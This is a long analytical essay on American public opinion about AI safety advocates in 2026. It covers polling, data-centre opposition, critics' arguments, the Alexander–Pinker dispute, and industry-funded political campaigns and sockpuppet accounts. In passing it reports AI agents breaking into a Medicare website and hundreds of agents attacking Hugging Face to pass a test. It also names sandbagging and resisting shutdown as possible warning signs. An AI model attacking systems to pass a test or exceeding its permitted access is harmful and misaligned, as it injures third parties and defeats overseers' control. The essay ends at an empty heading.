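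Thirty percent of people who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects trusted nobody, a higher share than average. People who fear AI therefore do not necessarily trust those who warn about it.

The public supports safety rules, so it is not hostile to much of what the advocates ask for. But a voter can want independent safety tests and still think that the protesters outside OpenAI are cranks. The other answers probably reflect ignorance rather than dislike. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge if a model was safe, 56 percent said they did not know enough to have an opinion. Small campaign groups are surely less familiar than Anthropic.

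If a hostile minority exists, it may be concentrated among Trump's strongest supporters. Trump called the warnings a hoax, and in the October Ipsos poll 80 percent of Republicans who identified with his MAGA movement approved of his handling of AI, compared with 49 percent of other Republicans. But people can approve of Trump's policy without disliking the people he attacked. Pollsters could easily find out by asking whether respondents have a positive or negative view of a few named groups and people, as NBC does with politicians, and recording how many have never heard of them.

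### Why wide agreement moves few votes

Before September, few voters put AI first among the issues they wanted politicians to discuss. For *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026) asked 2,779 registered voters in July which one issue they most wanted candidates for Congress to talk about. Economic issues came first with 29 percent. AI did not reach 4 percent, the lowest share listed. In the spring, only 6 percent of the senior congressional aides surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues.

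AI looked more important to voters a month after Coxon's resignation. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), published on October 8, found that 44 percent of registered voters called AI very important to their vote. That put it 11th of 16 issues, just ahead of climate policy but far behind the economy, which 84 percent called very important.

Much of the difference between July and October comes from how the question was asked. Respondents in July could name only one issue, whereas voters in October rated each issue separately and could call all of them very important. The 16 percentages add up to 823, so the average voter gave the top rating to about eight issues.

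Poll respondents can support two goals without giving up either, but legislators may have to choose between them. El Balad reports that 81 percent of people in Quinnipiac's September poll put safety ahead of leading the race to innovate, and 69 percent thought it important to keep competing with China.

Voters also need to see a difference between the parties before an issue can guide their vote. In July, 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, the highest share for any of the 12 issues Daniller and colleagues asked about. This may have begun to change by October, when the Ipsos poll found that 26 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI and 19 percent the Republicans, though 49 percent trusted neither. The two parties had been about level in April.

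The events of September probably made AI a more important issue, but the polls cannot show by how much. AI was still not a leading issue in the November election. When voters chose their most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second, according to CBS News (2026).

### Data centres

Opposition to data centres has had more practical effect than any other form of dislike of AI. Gallup reported in May that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their local area, and 48 percent strongly opposed it (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). In October, Ipsos found that 72 percent opposed one in their community. Among Democrats the figure was 81 percent, and among Republicans 58 percent.

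In the same Ipsos poll, 66 percent opposed new data centres anywhere in the United States, only six points fewer than opposed one nearby, so the opposition is not just a wish to have them built somewhere else. Opposition was also high in cities, at 69 percent, although city residents are much less likely to have one built near them.

Supporting these projects makes politicians less popular. Pew Research Center found that 61 percent of voters dislike leaders who back data centres in their area, while 8 percent like them. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that in NBC's November exit poll, 23 percent of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that they were a major factor for over half of voters, though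 not the most crucial one. The congressional aides were therefore right that the subject would not be voters' top concern, but they may have underestimated its influence.

Voters also approved 40 of 41 ballot measures that limited data centres, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers. The count is slightly too high because it includes a Kansas measure against a type of battery storage. The researchers also found in August that opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democratic candidates, after accounting for party and ideology. That does not prove data centres changed anyone's vote, because people may adopt the positions of candidates they already prefer.

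Few opponents of data centres give the same reasons as AI safety advocates. When the same researchers asked 1,000 adults to explain their views in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent noise and other effects on their quality of life, and 10 percent the cost of utilities. Only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns on AI safety, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent voters' angst about being replaced by AI. This view has some support, because CBS found that people who expect more harm than good from AI tend to oppose data centres. But even Steinhauser talked about jobs, energy prices and corruption, not extinction.

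The two movements also have little contact, in one blogger's experience. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) describes asking the technology critic Paris Marx at a book talk why activists who warn of extinction from AI and protesters against data centres seem so disconnected, and says the audience laughed. One left-wing event isn't representative of local campaigns in Ohio or Texas, but the two groups do want different things. A town might accept a quiet data centre that uses little water, whatever AI model it runs, while many advocates would accept the data centre if the model were safe.

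Safety rules might weaken local opposition to data centres. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 57 percent of voters supported banning a local data centre that would operate under no AI-specific rules. Support for a ban fell to 38 percent when the data centre would have mandatory safeguards.

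## Why critics distrust the advocates

Polls do not show how many people distrust AI safety advocates, but critics have explained their own distrust at length. Some suspect the advocates' motives and accuse them of selling AI or helping large companies control the market. Others think even sincere warnings do harm by distracting the public, speeding up AI development or encouraging violence. Still others think the warnings are wrong. Proof that an advocate is honest would answer only the first objection.

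### Advertising the product

Some critics believe that warnings about AI risk are advertising. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, describes the logic behind this belief as the idea that an AI smart enough to kill everyone must be smart enough to run your business. He then argues against it. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, makes a limited version of the accusation in *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), saying that a few company founders have used the supposed dangers of their technology to attract investors.

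Philip Ball argues in Prospect that Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He adds that the industry now seems to believe the myth itself, so his criticism does not depend on anyone lying. A warning of extinction supports this myth as well as a promise of miracles does, because both portray the technology to the public as immensely powerful.

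Alexander replies that many worried experts, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have nothing to sell, while Yann LeCun, who is not worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Alexander adds that some company leaders were worried before they had companies. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Dario Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others discussed strategy for dealing with dangerous AI, in a conversation with a 62-page transcript. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei hired a policy adviser who suggested a coalition of AI developers to prevent an arms race. The adviser recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money.

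The dates are strong evidence that Amodei did not invent the fear to sell a chatbot. They are weaker evidence about other executives, or about what a company does with a sincere fear once it has a product to sell. Hinton is an imperfect example of an outsider, since he had worked at Google for years.

A sincere warning can still be wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. That shows he meant what he said, but people have also given up fortunes for false beliefs. Nor does a financial interest make a warning false. A roofer who says the roof is about to leak may be right, even though he will profit from the repair.

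Company records of how executives decide when to talk about danger would help settle whether they do so to promote their companies, as would evidence that such talk raises sales or investment. When Sam Altman joined the call for a slowdown in September 2026, he also postponed OpenAI's share sale, which is some evidence that he was not trying to attract investors.

### What AI researchers told the pollsters

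Alexander's main evidence about independent experts is a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations in December 2024 to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences the year before. About 10 percent responded, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The results came out in September 2026.

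The researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median estimate was 10 percent, and 26 percent of researchers put the chance at 25 percent or more. Some very high estimates raised the mean to about 18 percent. The median was 5 percent in the previous round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

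These figures show that serious concern extends well beyond the AI companies and a few campaign groups. The survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less, so the figures do not establish Alexander's claim that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders. While 72 percent wanted more research on AI safety, respondents were divided on the pace of AI development, with 34 percent preferring slower development, 34 percent faster and 29 percent the current pace.

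One objection is that the survey's questions put the idea of extinction into respondents' heads. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, refused to take part in the 2023 round for this reason, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Wording did affect other answers. In the 2024 round, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098.

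Katja Grace, who leads the survey, responds to such objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, mostly using data from the 2023 round. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end. Half were asked about everyday risks such as misinformation before extinction came up. The most useful check looked at people who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate was 5 percent, the same as the whole group's, so enthusiasts for AI safety did not produce that figure. This check cannot correct for people like Dietterich, who left because they disliked the questions, though Grace thinks they are few. Grace also accepts that the estimates are rough, since people who know how to build AI may not know how to predict its effect on civilisation.

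*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, that seems to point the other way. Only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question. Tech Brew (2025) published figures showing that 54 percent saw more benefits than risks in AI, while 9 percent saw more risks. Karanam, a member of the team, answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not".

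That goes too far, because the 3 percent figure covers only people's *main* concern. A researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent and still worry more about fake news already in circulation. The larger survey also had a response rate of just 4 percent, according to AI Impacts. Advocates can fairly say that many researchers take existential risk seriously, but not that it is most researchers' main concern.

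### Crowding out immediate harms

The distraction hypothesis is more convincing as a claim about institutions than about readers. When Hoes and Gilardi showed readers headlines about extinction, they did not lose interest in immediate harms. Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert who worked on the larger survey, argues in Prospect that people who write rules for "a future fantasy" lose sight of who has power now. Ball's list of neglected problems includes the theft of creative work, the hidden harm to the people who prepare data for AI, and society's growing dependence on one industry.

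After one of OpenAI's agents broke into a website belonging to Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, Korman (2026) wrote in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* that the real danger was mundane and that AI companies were making it worse by fixating on a future "machine god". A company that neglected ordinary computer security while preparing for superintelligence would deserve this criticism even if superintelligence were a real danger.

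Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* adds that fear could deprive people of AI's benefits. An AI able to design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against it, so a ban would prevent both. The example is less reassuring than it sounds because an attacker needs to release a virus only once, while defenders have to make a vaccine and get it to billions of people.

Experts do not seem to be neglecting immediate harms. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 percent said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 percent for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They thought that five of the risks would still have a more than 10 percent chance of catastrophic results by 2030 even if people took practical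 precautions:

- dangerous AI capabilities
- weapons and cyberattacks
- environmental harm
- inequality and unemployment
- the concentration of power

The last three are common complaints from people who accuse the advocates of distraction. But "catastrophic" here could mean a loss of $100 billion, a much lower threshold than extinction.

Researchers could test whether institutions are distracted by counting the laws, hearings, regulators and research grants devoted to immediate harms before and after 2023. The critics would have a good case if these fell as attention to existential risk grew, but not if both grew together. Testing Korman's version would mainly require knowing how AI companies divide their staff and money between ordinary security and research on future systems.

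### Rules that suit the largest companies

Safety rules can protect big companies even when they apply to every company. If every AI developer had to spend $5 million a year on audits, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 percent of it, while one with $10 million would spend half. Ng accuses companies that train large models of pressing governments for rules that would burden their rivals, including developers who let anyone download their models. The Dossier describes Amodei's call for a slowdown as an attempt to create a cartel, and reports that Vice-President JD Vance called the campaign for regulation a possible "Trojan horse" for established companies.

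Alexander thinks such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". The large companies are also divided. The Dossier itself reports that Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Salesforce joined Nvidia and Palantir in warning Congress against blanket restrictions on openly available models. So many large technology companies would be unlikely to oppose a plot that benefited them all. But Anthropic and OpenAI could gain from rules that hurt the others.

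Amodei's long record of concern is a weak defence here, because an executive may sincerely believe in a rule and still tailor it to what his own company can afford.

The companies' influence over the people who check their work is a more concrete problem. In November 2026, the evaluation group METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was going roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks there, but Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, saying it could help competitors. METR gets access only because Anthropic allows it, which makes it much less independent than a bank examiner.

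A legal right to inspect AI companies would reduce this dependence, but it would mean more regulation, which The Dossier opposes. Whether a law amounts to regulatory capture depends on details such as whether it exempts small developers and who chooses and pays the evaluators. It would also be revealing if a company that had asked for regulation fought the parts that cost it most.

### Similar suspicions on the right and left

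Critics on the right and left both think a small group in California is using fear to gain authority it has not earned. The right worries mainly about who would end up in control. The Dossier says Altman spent years promoting an international regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programmes. It calls the idea a "U.N. for AI" and compares a deal with China to the Paris climate agreement. Readers who already distrust international bodies and officially approved experts can hear a call for AI safety as another attempt to take decisions away from Americans.

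Ball and the linguist Emily Bender start from distrust of corporations. They think the industry has persuaded the public that its progress is inevitable and that only insiders understand the technology. Even a frightened employee can strengthen that belief, because reporters respond by asking the industry what to do. Bender wants other kinds of experts to counter the companies' power.

The Dossier claims that an ideological movement uses AI companies to gain political control, whereas Ball argues that the companies benefit from an ideology they have come to believe. The Dossier opposes slowing AI development or creating an international regulator, while Ball's allies want stricter control of existing AI.

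Distrust of corporations can also lead people to accept the warnings. Ball considers warnings from inside the industry part of its myth, but some politicians treat them as an admission of guilt. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, asking how many more scientists and engineers at AI companies must speak out before Congress acts. She wants a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Bernie Sanders cites Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction.

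### A small, wealthy and insular circle

Mother Jones describes AI safety as a small world in which a circle of nonprofits has nearly monopolised the term. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who warned in autumn 2026 that AI might soon be able to overpower humanity, is married to Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board who issued a similarly grave warning. These connections don't make their warnings wrong, but agreement among people who share friends, donors and reading lists is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers.

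The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the circle also shares a bad way of reasoning. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker complains that its members begin with a couple of assumptions and keep adding dubious ones. This can make a conclusion seem more certain than it is. If an argument depends on five assumptions, each with an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is:

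0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

The argument for doom needs all five assumptions to hold, which is a good reason to doubt anyone who is sure of it. But a one-in-three chance of extinction would still be an appalling risk. If each assumption had only a 10 percent chance of being true, the chance of all five being true would be 1 in 100,000, so critics need to show that the assumptions are very weak, not just that there are several. Even if this argument fails, catastrophe could still come about in another way.

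Many advocates agree that the movement is too insular. Transformer describes a survey from about 2024 in which 17 prominent AI safety experts named the field's mistakes. They most often complained that its arguments were too theoretical and that it was too closed to outsiders. Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, said the field relied too much on fundraising and private deals. He thought outsiders could not easily tell whether it was acting on its stated motives or seeking power, since both would lead to much the same behaviour. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, compared the leading AI companies to oil companies founded by people who were extremely worried about climate change.

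The insularity was partly deliberate. For years, many advocates preferred to persuade researchers, executives and officials in private because they feared public attention would start a race to build superintelligence. Transformer argues that their silence left room for industry lobbyists and populist politicians. It also left out many people already affected by AI, such as graduates looking for work and women whose faces appear in fake pornography.

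Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, defends the quieter approach. He thinks the movement's best assets are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run mass campaign could ruin both. He also fears the reverse of the distraction hypothesis, that popular causes such as stopping data centres would push existential risk out of legislation. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First answers that Congress will pass laws on AI anyway, and that organised groups of voters will decide what is in them.

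The best answer to the charge of insularity would come from people who examined the arguments closely but had no ties to the movement's donors or social circle. The AI Impacts survey is a start, although most of its respondents gave quick estimates and had not studied the subject in depth.

### Predictions that fail or cannot fail

The writer Casey Mock says the advocates' predictions have almost all been wrong. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, quotes Mock approvingly. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus supports work on AI safety but fears that after false alarms, nobody will listen to a real one.

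Other critics say some of the predictions cannot be tested. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that there is no standard argument or text for them to answer. They published the essay through their own AI company, Mechanize, and they too have an interest in the dispute because the company's opponents say its work will destroy the world.

*AI 2027* is a test case because it gives dates. In its worse ending, AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. The scenario treated 2027 as the most likely single year for the decisive advance in AI, but its median estimates were somewhat later, meaning the advance was more likely than not to come after 2027. In autumn 2026 Kokotajlo, the lead author, said that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, now seemed likely in 2027 "after all". Forecasters should revise their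 estimates when the evidence changes, but critics may find such revisions evasive.

The sceptics' own predictions have done badly. In summer 2025 Marcus wrote that he could hardly find any field in which language models acted without human intervention, and that forecasts of human-level AI within two or three years did not "pass the sniff test". About a year later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face together, and an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. AI researchers in general have also brought their forecasts forward. In 2016 they gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061, and by the end of 2024 that date had moved to 2042.

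Advocates who expected rapid progress were therefore closer to the truth than many of their critics. But being right about AI's abilities does not show that AI will escape human control, and a forecast of extinction cannot be confirmed in time to act on it. Both sides could instead predict events that would come earlier, such as an AI hiding its abilities from testers or resisting being switched off. Forecasts of abilities are already specific enough to score. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI would succeed at 80 percent of software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters, who have outstanding records of prediction, and 2037 among the public.

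### Alexander and Pinker

On September 20, 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate, saying that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous". Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, saying that debates reward clever put-downs and are a poor way to find the truth. He said he had attacked ideas, not people, and apologised for any unintended offence. The distinction is fair, but Pinker had blurred it in 2023 by attributing a bad habit of thought to a whole community.

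In the letter, Pinker admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news summary. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and wants independent oversight and careful safety engineering. But he thinks doomsday scenarios are based on confusing intelligence with a desire to dominate. His favourite example of a preposterous scenario is the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and turns everything, including people, into paperclips.

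Pinker also denies that intelligence is a single quantity that can keep growing until it produces an all-knowing machine. He argues that any mind is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replied in an open letter of his own that GPT-6 is obviously more intelligent than GPT-3, and that nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just short of human ability. He cited research in which a single factor explained about 80 percent of the differences between AI models' scores on a given test, which means that models good at one task tend to be good at others. He also mentioned a joke paper that "proves" machines can never be larger than people because objects can be long but thin, even though a cruise ship is larger than a person.

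Alexander made the stronger argument about ability, particularly since Pinker had doubted in 2023 that AI would improve exponentially. But Pinker's point about dominance still holds, because high ability does not determine what a system will try to do. His point offers limited comfort, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to pass a test, and their attack can be explained without supposing they wanted power. The crucial question is whether developers can control the way much more capable systems pursue the goals they are given, and neither man's argument about the nature of intelligence settles it.

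On November 23, Pinker (2026) returned to the subject at much greater length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He objected to Alexander's estimate that the chance of extinction is between one in five and one in three. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a parody in the novelist's voice, quotes Pinker's description of such estimates as "moods with decimal points". Robbins also notes that both Pinker and Alexander consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it. But Alexander wants an international agreement to slow AI down, which goes well beyond the safety engineering that Pinker recommends.

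### Speeding up the race

Marcus accuses the advocates of helping to cause what they feared. He argues that they gave AI companies free publicity and convinced the White House that the technology was vital to national survival by insisting that language models would soon transform the world. Mock adds that they spent years imagining uncontrollable machines but failed to consider what the people running the US government would do with AI. Both cite a dispute between Anthropic and the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Amodei refused to let the military use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or for drones that act without human control, and Hegseth turned to OpenAI instead.

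Marcus says only that hype was "perhaps in part" the reason for Hegseth's aggressiveness, and he offers no evidence of what influenced Hegseth. Armed forces have other reasons to want AI, including its usefulness and fear of China. The accusation does not depend on Marcus's low opinion of the technology, because helping to speed up AI would be a worse mistake if it is as powerful as the advocates say.

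The industry's early years provide better evidence. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* helped inspire OpenAI, according to Transformer. Jaan Tallinn invested early in DeepMind, and Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. People who feared dangerous AI thus helped found or finance companies that later raced to build it, usually in the hope that more careful developers would get there first.

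It is harder to say how much sooner AI arrived as a result. Google had its own money and leading researchers, and ChatGPT's popularity gave every competitor a commercial reason to hurry. Letters and investment records from the time could show how often founders and donors acted out of fear of AI rather than for expected profit.

In the early cases, the people most clearly moved to build AI by the advocates' ideas were founders and wealthy donors, the kind of audience the advocates had chosen to persuade. This also complicates the advocates' old reason for avoiding publicity, which was that they worried a public alarm would start a race.

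## Organised campaigns against the advocates

Many critics came on their own to distrust AI safety advocates, but groups funded by AI investors also spread suspicion deliberately. Public records show who funds some of these groups, and reporters have found paid posts and anonymous accounts. Nobody has shown that a single organiser directed the attacks on the advocates in September 2026. The advocates also have rich donors, political committees and paid video makers.

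### The Model Republic analysis

Tyler Johnston published the most detailed study of those attacks on September 25, 2026, in the newsletter Model Republic. Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts attacking the advocates, then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. Some posts called effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tied AI safety to the "woke left". Others criticised METR, which evaluates AI models, or argued that existing liability laws make new regulation unnecessary.

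Versions of these arguments had circulated for a long time, but each spiked immediately after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Johnston thinks METR became a target because Dario Amodei published an essay a few days later calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies.

The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) is a longer example of the attack on METR. It compares AI evaluators to the disinformation experts who advised social media companies, whom the foundation regards as censors. It also points out that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders, and that METR works with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half of its money from the US government. None of this bears on whether METR's tests are any good, but the comparison gives readers who resent social media moderation a reason to distrust a group they had probably never heard of.

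According to Johnston, much of the activity came from an overlapping set of accounts tied to the AI industry, its political groups and the White House. He names the political groups Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the *All-In* podcast, which David Sacks co-hosts. Some of the heaviest posters, such as Mike Adams, the self-described "Health Ranger", had no known ties to the industry. A few were on the left and dismissed the warnings as industry hype.

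This is good evidence that people with a financial or political interest in light regulation promoted the attacks, but weak evidence that they planned them together. Johnston chose the accounts because they had taken part, so the sample cannot be used to estimate what share of the hostility on X came from the industry. The spike is also unsurprising, since Coxon's thread was one of the biggest AI stories of the year. Accounts that defended the advocates probably posted much more that week too. People who share investments, friends and political views can also make the same argument on the same day without instructions.

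AI tools make mistakes when they select or classify text, but random errors would be unlikely to create a spike on one date. A count of posts also doesn't measure how many people read them or changed their minds.

Johnston is an AI safety campaigner. He founded the Midas Project, a watchdog that scrutinises AI companies, and Model Republic publishes its investigations. OpenAI had also served him with a subpoena in 2025, so he had a personal dispute with the industry he was writing about. He acknowledges that many well-funded groups are trying to spread warnings about AI, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. Proving coordination would require evidence such as payment records, shared drafts or messages telling people what to post.

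### Election money on both sides

Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI rules, started in August 2025. Sledge (2026) explains in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that it follows the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 method of collecting a huge sum, rewarding friendly candidates from both parties and punishing hostile ones. Leading the Future's main rival, Public First, started a few months later.

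Most of the figures in the table come from three reports: Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign*, the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) and Hashim's *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm* (2026).

| Group | What it wants | Known donors | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
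| Leading the Future | A single, light set of national rules | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | More than $125 million raised by March 2026 |
| Meta's main super PACs | AI-friendly candidates in state elections | Meta | $65 million |
| Public First | Stricter oversight of AI | Anthropic, Dario Amodei | Goal of $50 million |
| Innovation Council Action | Deregulation and support for President Trump's AI policy | Not disclosed | Promised $100 million, which never appeared |

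Andreessen and Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave Leading the Future $12.5 million each. So did Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna. Andreessen Horowitz has billions of dollars invested in AI start-ups, so its founders have a direct interest in how the government regulates those companies.

OpenAI says that the Brockmans gave the money personally and that the company neither funds nor directs Leading the Future. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* gives reasons to doubt how separate the two are. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, helped set up the group, though he says he is no longer involved in running it. The head of the group's sister organisation called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a reporter, which OpenAI denied. According to one policy strategist in Washington, congressional offices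 routinely describe what Leading the Future wants as what OpenAI wants.

A spokesman for Leading the Future told the Los Angeles Times that the group did not want to surrender America's technological future to "extreme ideological gatekeepers". But it planned advertisements about subjects such as jobs and immigration, sometimes with no mention of AI. Much of its money therefore probably paid for ordinary campaigning and did little to spread suspicion of the advocates.

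Public First is hard to classify. Safety advocates started it, but its donors include Amodei, who gave $1 million and heads Anthropic, a leading AI company that will have to follow whatever rules Congress passes. Anthropic pledged $20 million in February 2026 and, according to Sledge, gives its money to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it goes to elections.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York Democrat whom Leading the Future attacked. The networks became much more cautious as anger over data centres and jobs grew. By late October, only 5 percent of the direct spending that Sledge analysed had gone to contested races in the general election. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was.

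Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms. This total includes Anthropic's money as well as money from Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz, so it is easily misused as a measure of spending against strict rules. The safety groups and their individual donors had spent $48 million by mid-October. The opponents of strict rules clearly had more election money, but both sides had substantial funds.

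### Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future

Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, launched Innovation Council Action in March 2026 with Sacks's endorsement. The group developed a scorecard ranking legislators by how closely they follow Trump's AI agenda, as Fox News' *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push* reports. Popular Information found pages that the group had posted on its website and later removed, which described concerns about AI's safety, energy use and effect on jobs as "hoaxes".

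The group is a 501(c)(4), a type of American nonprofit that may take part in politics without naming its donors but must disclose direct spending on federal elections. In June, Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* reported that a search of federal and state records had found no such spending. An officer of the group had filed to dissolve it in April and reversed the decision 11 minutes later. One of its videos had 15 views. The group replied that earlier reports about its spending and structure were still accurate.

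A filing in Utah later showed that two of the group's three directors were senior executives at Craft Ventures, Sacks's investment firm. The third appears to be a consultant who manages donor relations for Vice-President JD Vance. Craft told Hashim that it was not a donor to the group or involved with it, and that its employees may sit on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. The filing shows that the group has close ties to Sacks's colleagues, but not that Sacks controls it or that Craft funds it. By autumn the group had a registered lobbyist and was regularly posting videos of Sacks and of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

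Even less is known about Alliance for the Future. Johnston calls it an anti-regulation "dark money" group, meaning it does not reveal its donors, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the AI industry funds it.

### Paid posts and anonymous accounts

The strongest evidence of a concealed campaign involves Build American AI, the nonprofit sister of Leading the Future. In spring 2026 a marketing agency working for it offered money to Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers and politics. Lorenz reported the offer in WIRED. Agencies were offering fees such as $5,000 for a TikTok video that presented Chinese AI as a danger to Americans. According to a passage of the article reproduced by Tech Oversight Project (2026), two parenting influencers, one with 412,000 followers, praised American AI in posts for the campaign. They labelled the posts as advertisements but did not say who had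 paid for them.

This part of the campaign promoted the industry and did not attack its critics. However, Johnston had reported a week earlier that Build American AI was paying a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" to smear critics of the industry. Leading the Future replied that an outside vendor had used the service without its knowledge and that it had ended the arrangement.

*A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, by Lorenz and Johnston, links two anonymous X accounts to Build American AI. One, "Doomers are dumb", appeared in July 2025, ten days after the nonprofit filed its founding papers, and at first posted ordinary jokes. In October, around the time the nonprofit began campaigning in public, the account started posting relentlessly about AI and quarrelling with the other, "Jonathan Doomer", which claimed to belong to a man who had quit his job to warn people about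 the technology. Both accounts began posting about AI on the same day.

If one organisation was behind both accounts, it was attacking the advocates while posing as a badly behaved one. Obsolete describes a "Jonathan Doomer" post that showed an assault rifle. The matching dates are only circumstantial evidence, but they are more specific evidence than a general rise in hostile posts.

In early 2026 Johnston found more than a dozen conservative accounts that had posted nearly identical attacks on the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill that Nvidia opposed, within 27 hours. Two of the posts contained the same typo. Johnston's *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign* describes five accounts that posted seven similar messages against a Florida data centre bill a few weeks later. He suspects a public relations firm that pays conservative influencers, but admits that he has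 no "smoking gun" and that the funding is unclear. Identical wording is better evidence of coordination than similar opinions, so somebody was probably organising posts about AI policy, but the targets were bills rather than advocates. The messages may not have had much influence, since the Florida bill passed its first committee by 24 votes to 1.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

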